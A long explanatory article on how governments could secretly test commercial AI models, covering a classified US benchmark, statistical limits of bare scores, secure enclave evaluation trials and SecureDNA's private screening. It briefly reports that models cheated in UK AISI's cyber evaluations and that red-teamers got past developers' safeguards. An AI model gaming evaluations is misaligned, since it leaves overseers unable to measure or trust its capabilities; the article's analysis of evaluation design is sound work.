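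Readers have disagreed about which determination this means. Grammatically, it is most likely the choice of threshold. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes it to mean the decision on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. Senator Budd's office took it to mean the decision on when to share an assessment. The public text does not settle the matter, and the documents that might are secret or unpublished.

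The second is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it would stifle innovation. The order also says that the section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

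The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model could score below the threshold and still give expert help with a dangerous pathogen. The order does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For weapons knowledge, the government still depends on CAISI's agreements and on separate arrangements such as NNSA's with Anthropic. The benchmark also does not check the filters placed around models, and the order does not specify whether the agencies should test a model with its safeguards on or off.

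The order is still the most detailed public description of how the US government would run a secret test of commercial AI models. A similar test for weapons knowledge would raise the same questions about who sets the standard and what the company learns.

### What the government has done since June

A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, government staff went through the framework with leading AI companies, which agreed to the arrangement, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

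The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House still chose not to publish the framework, and only participating companies were to get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it.

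Sources who leaked details of the framework told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, which excludes open models that anyone can download. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define these two conditions. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Models submitted at that stage might include their filters, which would affect their scores, but the leaked details do not confirm this.

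In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). None of these accounts names a model that has gone through the classified benchmark.

Critics doubt that the program is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after Trump signed the order, forcing Anthropic to withdraw them temporarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Both events came before the framework was finished. But if a bad result on a secret test can delay a product,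 the company has good reason to want to know what it got wrong. The Brennan Center expects testers and developers to sometimes disagree about how serious a weakness is and how to fix it, and considers 30 days a short time to resolve such disagreements.

### What a bare score tells a developer

Neither CAISI nor the NSA has announced a hidden test for a company's weapons filter, but a hypothetical one shows how little a score alone would reveal. Suppose an agency runs the filter on 200 secret conversations that its experts consider concerning, then tells the company that the filter caught 180 of them, or 90%.

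The score has a margin of error because the 200 conversations are a sample of all the concerning conversations that users might have. At 95% confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 percentage points either way. The true detection rate is probably between 86% and 94%, if the test conversations resemble real ones.

The company also does not know which 20 conversations the filter missed. Suppose the test covers ten topics with 20 conversations each. The filter would score 90% whether it missed two on every topic or all 20 on a single topic that the company's rules left out. In the first case, the company could lower its threshold slightly and accept more false alarms. In the second, a lower threshold might do little, and the company would have to write a new rule.

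The company could also raise its score without improving the filter, because a filter that flagged every conversation would catch all 200. To prevent this, the agency has to include harmless conversations in the test, and the most useful ones closely resemble the concerning ones. The agency has to keep these harmless conversations secret as well.

Suppose the company changes the filter and the next score is 186 out of 200. The new filter may have caught six more conversations and lost none. If the change made no real difference, six changed results would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time, so this would be fairly good evidence of progress. But the new filter may instead have caught 16 of the earlier misses and missed 10 that the old one caught. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about a third of the time. Only the agency can tell these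 two cases apart, because the company sees just the three-point rise in the score.

More detailed feedback would make repairs easier, but it would also reveal more of the test.

| What the agency reports | What the company can do with it | What the report gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to keep working | At most 1 bit |
| Total caught | Notice large changes | At most 7.7 bits |
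| Total for each of ten topics | Find a weak topic | At most 44 bits, and the names of the topics |
| The missed conversations | Write rules and retrain the filter | The text of 20 secret questions |

Scores by topic are an imprecise compromise. If the filter catches 18 of the 20 conversations on one topic, its true detection rate there could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. The names of the topics may also be secret, for example if one refers to an obscure step in weapons production.

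Giving the company the missed conversations helps it most but uses up part of the test. The company can retrain its filter until it catches all 20. A second run on the same 200 conversations would then give a score of nearly 100%, even if the filter still missed a tenth of new ones. Dropping the 20 from the test would not help, because the old filter already caught the other 180. The agency needs new conversations, and it has to get them from the same few experts who wrote the first set.

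An official could describe the weakness in general terms instead, or write new examples that are safe to release. NNSA did something similar when it turned its classified testing into a list of indicators. This feedback is slow because someone has to review each release, and the company may misunderstand a vague description.

Under the executive order, developers receive assessments only "as appropriate", so a company might learn only whether its model is covered, which is even less than a total score. Hickok expects participating companies to find out how their own models scored, but she warns that developers without security clearances may not.

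### Criticism of the secret threshold

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use detailed tests of hacking ability to evaluate or improve their own systems. Hickok accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect.

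Hickok objects that outsiders such as small AI companies, academics and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is, how the government chose it or whether the government applies it consistently. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or sets vehicle safety rules, it publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

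Consistency is a concern because scores near a threshold depend partly on luck. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and the threshold is 60%. A model that solves 58% of such tasks on average would reach 60% in about three runs out of ten. A careful examiner would allow for this, perhaps by repeating the test, but outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA does.

The way examiners run a test can also change the result. UK AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A threshold therefore means little unless the examiner also fixes the computing budget. In July 2026, the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because it published these findings, other testers can check their own tests for the same problems. If the NSA's benchmark has similar flaws, only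 people with access to it can find them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that one official has too many roles. Liu reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it. Without outside validation, no other party with technical expertise can catch errors.

Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors who already have security clearances. The candidates are federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit or university-run institutes that work mainly for the government. They include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centers don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model is covered.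 Government agencies would still make the final decision.

Liu acknowledges that another assessor would take time and resources, but she considers this manageable because these centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She does not estimate how much would be needed, and the time could be a problem if the assessor had to work within the 30-day review. It would be easier for the assessor to examine the benchmark and threshold beforehand, and to check only disputed results during a review.

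The centers would also be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays them. They could probably catch a faulty question or a badly chosen threshold, but they might hesitate to accuse an important customer of treating a company unfairly. Their reports could be classified, so Hickok's journalists and small companies would have to trust a second institution whose work they could not read.

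Publishing the method while keeping the questions secret would address part of Hickok's complaint. CAISI does something like this in its unclassified work. According to NIST, the center has published a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities, open for public comment until February 2027. Outsiders can criticize the statistics and test design in such a guide without seeing the questions. The NSA could in principle publish similar information about its benchmark, such as the number of tasks, the margin of error and the rule for borderline cases.

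### What UK AISI shares

UK AISI publishes some of its findings but shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has released dozens of its tests for anyone to use, along with reports on the hacking abilities of named American models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its report on Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

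As in its 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute gives developers more than a score by telling them how its testers got past their safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, told the newspaper that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer also reported that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may explain some of the difference. CAISI may also have reported problems that the companies did not publish.

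UK AISI cannot force companies to act on its findings, and companies do not tell it how they train their leading models. If a British weapons expert noticed that a filter had missed a classified warning sign, the institute would need permission to explain the problem, as an American agency would.

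## Secure enclaves: the trials of 2024 and 2026

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In a secret test of an AI model, the examiner sends in the questions, the company sends in the model, and only a result both sides agreed on comes out. Engineers call this confidential computing.

The idea has had two public trials on AI models. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran one with UK AISI and Anthropic, using public material in place of real secrets. In 2026, Google let outside evaluators test one of its commercial models with questions Google could not see.

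### How an enclave hides data from the machine's operator

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent across a network. To calculate with the data, a computer normally has to decrypt it, and anyone who controls the operating system can then read it. Engineers design enclaves to withstand an attacker who controls all the ordinary software, including the operating system, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025).

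*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer fixes in each chip. The chip derives two keys from these numbers: a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a matching public key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so a cloud company employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The chip destroys the temporary key when the enclave stops.

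AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Both trials used Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. The hardware also encrypts the connection between the main processor and the GPU.

Users, who may be far from the machine, also need to know which software will receive their data. They find out through attestation, a report signed by the hardware. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the application, the layer below it calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs all the hashes. Before sending anything, a user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The user also supplies a random number, which the report must include to prove it is new. The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, and data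 encrypted with that key can be read only inside that enclave.

A hash is useful only if the user knows which program it belongs to. Programmers can solve this with reproducible builds. They publish the source code and a build process that always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can build the program and calculate its hash. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest outsider can expose the substitution by publishing the mismatched hashes.

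The users still have to examine the program, because the hardware protects harmful software as well as good software. An uninspected program might copy the data out of the enclave, and a flaw in a legitimate program could let an attacker in. Engineers therefore remove features that an ordinary computer needs, such as remote login, and restrict the messages that software can send out.

Users have to trust Intel or AMD for the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, because these are closed-source. These layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them to target one user. Trask and colleagues conclude that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat a customer. This assumes that nobody else has learned the chip's secret numbers.

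### How two parties share one enclave

An enclave by itself protects a customer from a cloud company, but in an AI test two customers also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their balance.

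An AI test is more complicated because both sides bring code as well as data. OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the exchange in seven steps:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that puts them to the model.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can turn the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
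3. Both sides check the attestation.
4. If necessary, each side provides a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents, so the other can write code that works with it.
5. Both sides upload their real material and code through encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive it.

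The sixth step is difficult when the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. Programs consist of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and many of these are public and cannot send data anywhere. If software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, the other side knows that those parts cannot leak its data, even if it can't tell what they calculate.

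The secrecy of a weapons test's marking rules therefore depends on whether they are in the data or in the code. A list of phrases that make an answer dangerous would stay secret in an encrypted data file, but the company would see it if an official wrote it into code that the company had to approve.

### The 2024 trial

The 2024 trial tested whether two organizations could complete these steps together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, in place of its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of a confidential test. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and one H100. Attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked it.

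A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the questions. Staff from both organizations then reviewed and approved all the code. The enclave received the real files, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher who had started it, deleted what remained and shut down.

Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the other 27 minutes preparing and approving the work. They approved code, so a test with 5,000 questions would not necessarily have taken them longer than one with five.

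The 28 minutes cover only the call. The organizers also wanted to judge the bureaucratic burden by how long each organization took to get permission for the trial, but they published no figure for that time. Permission would probably take much longer with real secrets, because a mistake in 2024 could have exposed only material that was already public.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) adds that Anthropic could read UK AISI's test code but not the biology data. The researcher could see GPT-2's full internal design, which did no harm because the model was public, but a company would not want to reveal the design of a commercial model. Participants also had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser.

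Beers and Toner concluded that a government and a company can negotiate shared control of a test and enforce it. They thought the largest models would require significant engineering but that the basic research problems had been solved. The trial's organizers, however, warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model, and they listed this as a problem for further research.

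### The 2026 trial

Google announced the second trial on August 27, 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) presented it mainly as a way to keep test questions out of a model's training data. They also expected it to be useful for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies.

This time both sides had something to protect. Google used the real weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons, and belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers who wrote the questions had signed strict nondisclosure agreements, and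 MLCommons had not shared the questions widely even with the experts who set the marking criteria.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the test. Its staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and marked the model's full answers, without seeing the model's weights. Google had the weights but saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

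The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, then tested the same model under the same conditions with its own private questions, which were designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. This is the closest public example of what a weapons agency might want, because a government tested a company's private model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

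| | 2024 | 2026, with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (private) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | AILuminate reserve set (private) |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Hardware | AMD processor, one Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, one Nvidia H100 |
| Attestation services | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Could both sides review all the code? | Yes | No |
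| Published time | 28 minutes 3 seconds | None |

The technical report on the trial describes the method and gives no scores for the model. Everyone who wrote it works for one of the five organizations involved. It doesn't describe any attempt by outside experts to extract the questions or the weights. The trial is good evidence that the procedure works with a real commercial model, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

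### What AVERI had to take on trust

AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. Under the plan for blacked-out code, Gemini would have had to run entirely on operations from public software libraries, but the model used some private operations. Trask and colleagues decided that replacing those would take too much engineering for this project. They told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. As a result, code that AVERI could not fully check handled AVERI's decrypted questions inside the enclave.

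Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outside parties have validated the build process. But each build requires private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running a version Google had listed, but could not build that version from source to check whether the hashes matched.

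Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google. In an ordinary cloud, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to cheat a customer. Here, AVERI was testing Google's own model and relied on Google's services to confirm that Google could not read the questions. The 2024 trial was stronger in this respect, since Microsoft ran the cloud and had no part in the test.

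Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, and it would have had little to gain from a few prompts about a small model. AVERI's decision was reasonable for a commercial benchmark, because MLCommons can write new questions to replace any that leak. A weapons agency would have more reason to insist on inspecting everything, because it cannot replace a leaked secret.

An evaluator may also want proof that the tested model is the one customers use. Beers and Toner wrote that future systems could include checks to stop a company from replacing an audited model with an unaudited one. They also noted that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the company had been able to refuse any test it disliked, and they suggested laws that would require companies to accept important research. Without such a law, a government would still need the company's consent to run a secret test.

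### Larger models and slow approvals

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 such GPUs, plus the memory it uses while running. Trask and colleagues say that the largest models are growing beyond this size and that testing them in enclaves will require clusters of many machines.

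Newer hardware has already removed part of this limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend the protection across several GPUs in one system and encrypt the links between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The Google trial's organizers still saw extending it to many separate machines as a future step.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck, as in 2024. They do not consider computing speed the main obstacle, and cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% extra computing for an H100 enclave, though neither trial published its own measurement. Their long-term goal is a standard process that needs almost no human effort.

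*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes similar obstacles across the industry. The researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research to rank ways of improving AI security, and confidential computing came fourth in importance. They found a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in regular use. Enclaves from different manufacturers have no common attestation standard, and companies do not know how to investigate a security incident when they cannot look inside the enclave. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper discloses that they could benefit from its recommendations.

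### Whether classified data could go into an enclave

The 2024 trial used public material, and the 2026 trial used questions that were confidential but apparently not classified by any government. An American agency would need permission to put classified questions in an enclave on a company's machine, even in encrypted form.

US rules already allow encrypted classified data outside secure buildings in some circumstances. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program lets agencies protect classified data with approved combinations of commercial products. The program is based on the principle that properly configured layers of such products can provide adequate protection. The NSA's *Capability Packages* describe the approved designs.

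Some of these designs let an agency send classified information across an untrusted network, such as a commercial one, using two independent layers of encryption. But the design for connecting separate sites requires the networks at both ends to operate at the same security level, so the data has to arrive at a network approved to hold it.

Another design encrypts stored data, so a device can count as unclassified while the data on it is locked. The encryption protects the data's secrecy but doesn't prevent tampering with a device that has left the control of authorized users, so each agency has to define when it will treat a device as lost.

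None of the published packages covers data in use, which is what an enclave protects. The questions have to be readable inside the chip for the model to answer them, so a running enclave that held classified questions would probably count as classified matter itself. The NSA's list does not rule out such use, because an agency might approve a particular system separately or under rules that are not public. But no public rule appears to let an agency treat an enclave on an unapproved commercial machine as a safe place for classified data. For Restricted Data, the Energy Department would presumably have to agree as well.

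Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of widely used enclaves. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip manufacturers accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks so that server enclaves would need very little extra computing. Many customers can accept this because they mainly want protection from other software on the machine and from curious administrators. An agency that wanted to hide its questions from an AI company would be less protected if that company owned the building where the machine stood.

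Foreign governments might also try to obtain an enclave's contents. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss protected hardware that would let auditors examine AI models without seeing their weights. They conclude that this hardware will need strong defenses against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and that these defenses require more research.

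If the agency used a machine in its own secure building, the usual physical and legal protections would cover the questions. The enclave would then mainly protect the company's weights from the government. That could make a company more willing to lend its best model, but the government would still have to approve the machine for classified work in the ordinary way.

The US government is studying the technology. On March 27, 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement covers testing AI systems when the data, models or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. It is meant to inform voluntary standards, and the examples it gives of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity. In May, NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026) invited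 comments on a draft blueprint for protecting the data that AI programs process in the cloud. Neither document authorizes the use of classified data.

### Training a filter inside an enclave

Both trials tested a finished model. A government that wanted to build its secret knowledge into a filter would have to go further and let the company's software train on secret examples. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that organizations could train models in cloud enclaves. But Gekker and colleagues found that current work concentrates on running models, and they listed protecting training as future work. No government or AI company appears to have announced training a weapons filter this way.

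The nearest system in regular use analyzes private text without being trained on it. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs inside an enclave and examines how people use Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones. The enclave protects individual users' data, and Google receives general findings about usage. This addresses the privacy half of the problem that Anthropic and NNSA faced. But Recorder's users contribute no classified information, and a weapons filter has to make a decision about each conversation rather than produce general findings.

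Training raises a further difficulty because the result is the filter itself. Officials can check a total score before they release it because it is a single number, but they can't check a filter's weights by reading them. Suppose a filter has a billion weights of two bytes each, which take up 2 gigabytes. If its secret training examples are 200 conversations of 1,000 characters each, they take up about 0.2 megabytes, so the filter's file has room for 10,000 copies of the whole set. The filter wouldn't necessarily store the conversations word for word, but the file's size doesn't rule this out.

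A filter that revealed classified information could not run on the company's ordinary servers. Keeping it in the enclave would protect the weights, but the company could not block anything without receiving the filter's decisions. Those decisions would show the company how the filter labels any conversation it chose to send.

### What an agreed result can reveal

An enclave can work perfectly and still reveal a secret, because it releases whatever result the two sides have approved. In the millionaires' puzzle, suppose one millionaire knows that the other has between $1 million and $2 million. The first can run the comparison repeatedly with false balances, starting at $1.5 million and halving the remaining range each time. Because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 runs are enough to find the other's balance to the nearest dollar, even though the program never outputs it and every attestation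 is correct.

In an AI test, sending the answers only to the evaluator avoids much of this problem. In the 2026 trial, the results went to AVERI, so Google could not learn about the questions from them. But a company that receives no results cannot use the test to improve its model or filter. Detailed feedback would reveal part of the test, with or without an enclave.

The slow approvals that Trask and colleagues want to eliminate offer some protection here. A person who approves each run may notice that the other side keeps asking for nearly the same comparison. An automatic system would approve all 20 runs unless someone had set a limit beforehand. With classified questions, an official would still have to decide whether each result was safe to release, since the enclave cannot make that decision.

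## Matching against a list nobody can read: DNA-synthesis screening and hashed answers

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem much like Anthropic's. They have to recognize orders that could help someone build a dangerous virus, but publishing a complete list of what to look for could help the people they are trying to stop. Customers also don't want outsiders to read their orders, which may contain trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, checks orders against a hazard list without showing the order to the list's keepers or the list to the DNA maker. Unlike an enclave, which locks readable data inside a chip, SecureDNA scrambles both the order and the list before comparing them, so the computer making the comparison never has a readable copy of either.

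### How the comparison works

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, usually written as letters. SecureDNA's software cuts each order into short overlapping stretches of a fixed length, and the list consists of stretches of the same length. The system then only has to check whether any stretch from the order exactly matches one on the list.

The two sides could not keep their data private just by hashing each stretch and comparing the results, as *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) explains. A hash function turns each stretch into a number that nobody can directly convert back, but the stretches are so short that either side could hash every possible one and look up the other's numbers. Mixing a secret key into the hash would keep outsiders from doing this, but both sides would need the key, so each could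 still crack the other's data.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to third parties, called keyservers. The 2024 preprint of the paper sets out the mathematics. For one stretch *x*, the exchange has five steps:

1. The DNA maker converts *x* into a number *M*(*x*) by a public rule, raises it to a random power *b*, and sends the result, *M*(*x*)ᵇ, to the keyservers. Cryptographers call this blinding, because it hides *x*.
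2. The keyservers raise the blinded number to the power of their secret key *k* and return *M*(*x*)ᵇᵏ.
3. The DNA maker removes the blinding by raising this to the power *c*, which is the inverse of *b*.
4. The DNA maker sends the result, *M*(*x*)ᵏ, to the database. The database holds *M*(*d*)ᵏ for every stretch *d* on the list, which the list's curators made earlier with the help of the same keyservers.
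5. The database reports whether the value is among those it holds.

The blinding cancels out because *bc* = 1:

((*M*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵏ)ᶜ = *M*(*x*)ᵏ.

An example with small numbers shows why the keyservers learn nothing. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose *M*(*x*) is 3, the random power is 4 and the secret key is 5. The DNA maker calculates 3⁴ = 81 and sends the remainder, 12. The keyservers raise 12 to the fifth power and return the remainder, 18. The inverse of 4 is 3 in this arithmetic, so the DNA maker cubes 18 and gets a remainder of 13. The remainder of 3⁵ = 243 is also 13, so the database will contain 13 if the stretch is on the list.

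The keyservers saw only the number 12. They would have seen the same number if *M*(*x*) had been 2 and the random power had been 10. For any stretch the customer might have ordered, some random power gives 12, so the keyservers can't learn anything about the order from that number. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

Anyone who held the whole key could still crack both the orders and the list, so SecureDNA splits it among several keyservers. In the toy version, two keyservers could hold the shares 7 and 9, which are the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2. The key, 5, is the line's height at position 0. Two points determine a line, so the two shares give the key (2 × 7 − 9 = 5), but one share alone is compatible with every possible key. The keyservers never need to combine their shares, because each raises the blinded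 number to a power based on its own share. They return 3 and 6, which the DNA maker multiplies to get 18. Baum and colleagues give an example with five keyservers, any three of which can do the calculation. The keyservers also replace the key regularly, so a thief would have to break into enough of them between two changes.

The database's operator learns the length of the order, which of the scrambled entries matched, and possibly whether another customer has ordered the same stretch of DNA. The DNA maker learns whether there was a match and, if so, refuses the order unless the customer has permission. A laboratory that works on a listed virus can get an electronic certificate from its biosafety officer, and SecureDNA then lets the order through and notifies the officer.

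All this assumes that the DNA maker wants to screen its orders, since no software can stop a company from ignoring the answer and making the DNA anyway. An AI company could ignore its filters too, but Anthropic went to NNSA because it wanted to block dangerous requests, so a system that assumes cooperation could still be useful.

### How secret the list is

When the preprint appeared, every entry in the database was a publicly known hazard, and the DNA maker could see which one an order had matched, so the cryptography was mostly protecting a selection of public information. Baum and colleagues suggest that nations could one day use the system to screen for emerging threats without publicly acknowledging them, but only after competitions in which outsiders attack the system. Only the researcher who reported a new hazard and one approved curator would know what it was.

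Matching against a list nobody can read would come close to giving NNSA and Anthropic what they lacked, which was a way for a company to block something without being told what it was. A refusal would still reveal that some part of the order was on the list. The keyservers limit how many stretches of DNA a DNA maker can check, so nobody can reconstruct the list by submitting guesses in bulk.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the system enforced that limit. The researchers found a flaw in how the computers prove their identity to one another, though they did not break the cryptography. The flaw weakened the limit under some conditions, and SecureDNA adopted their fix in version 1.1.0. SecureDNA staff also told the researchers that the system relies partly on monitoring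 for unusual behavior, which its published description had not mentioned.

The staff did not consider the secrecy of the list very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They were more concerned about the few new discoveries not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues disagreed and pointed out that a much simpler design would work if the list could be public. A list of nuclear secrets could not use that simpler design, and a flaw that a DNA company can fix with a software update could permanently expose those secrets.

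### How accurate it is

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on 67 million letters of DNA that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. It flagged 0.91% of the material and denied 0.41%. The researchers traced the flagged stretches to their sources and found no random false alarms. The denied orders were not necessarily malicious, since legitimate laboratories order parts of dangerous viruses for research. SecureDNA can establish that a stretch is on the list but cannot determine why the customer wants it.

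The US standards agency NIST ran a more independent test. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports how six screening tools, including SecureDNA, performed on 999 unlabeled DNA fragments, 499 concerning and 500 benign. Every tool detected at least 95% of the concerning fragments and classified at least 97% of all the fragments correctly. The paper does not link scores to named tools, so SecureDNA's exact result is not public.

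All six tools agreed with NIST on 923 fragments. One or two tools missed each of 43 concerning fragments, and one or two flagged each of 33 benign ones. Most disagreements came from different definitions of a concerning sequence. For example, some genes help a pathogen cause disease but also do routine work in harmless bacteria, and US guidelines do not specify exactly which functions count as routine. Cryptography can hide a list and accurately compare sequences against it, but people still have to decide what belongs on the list.

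NIST has also tested DNA providers monthly since August 2025, and SecureDNA is one of three organizations that distribute the tests. Each test has 1,000 sequences, only 400 of which count toward the score. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, the median provider detected 96.75% of the concerning sequences as of July 2026. Providers use various tools, so this figure describes the industry, not SecureDNA alone.

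### Use in 2026

There appears to be no public count of the companies that use SecureDNA. The biotechnology company Asimov has built SecureDNA into its design software, so DNA designers can use it before they place an order (Asimov, *SecureDNA Scanner*). *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published in June 2026, reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known DNA providers have screening that outsiders can identify.

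Some DNA-synthesis companies may screen orders without advertising it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US policy institute IFP, argues against publishing lists of companies that screen, because such lists would also show which companies don't. It compares screening to hidden radio trackers in cars. In cities that introduced the trackers, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. IFP still considers current screening inadequate and wants governments to require it. It doesn't blame the technology, since free screening tools already exist and checking who the customers are costs more.

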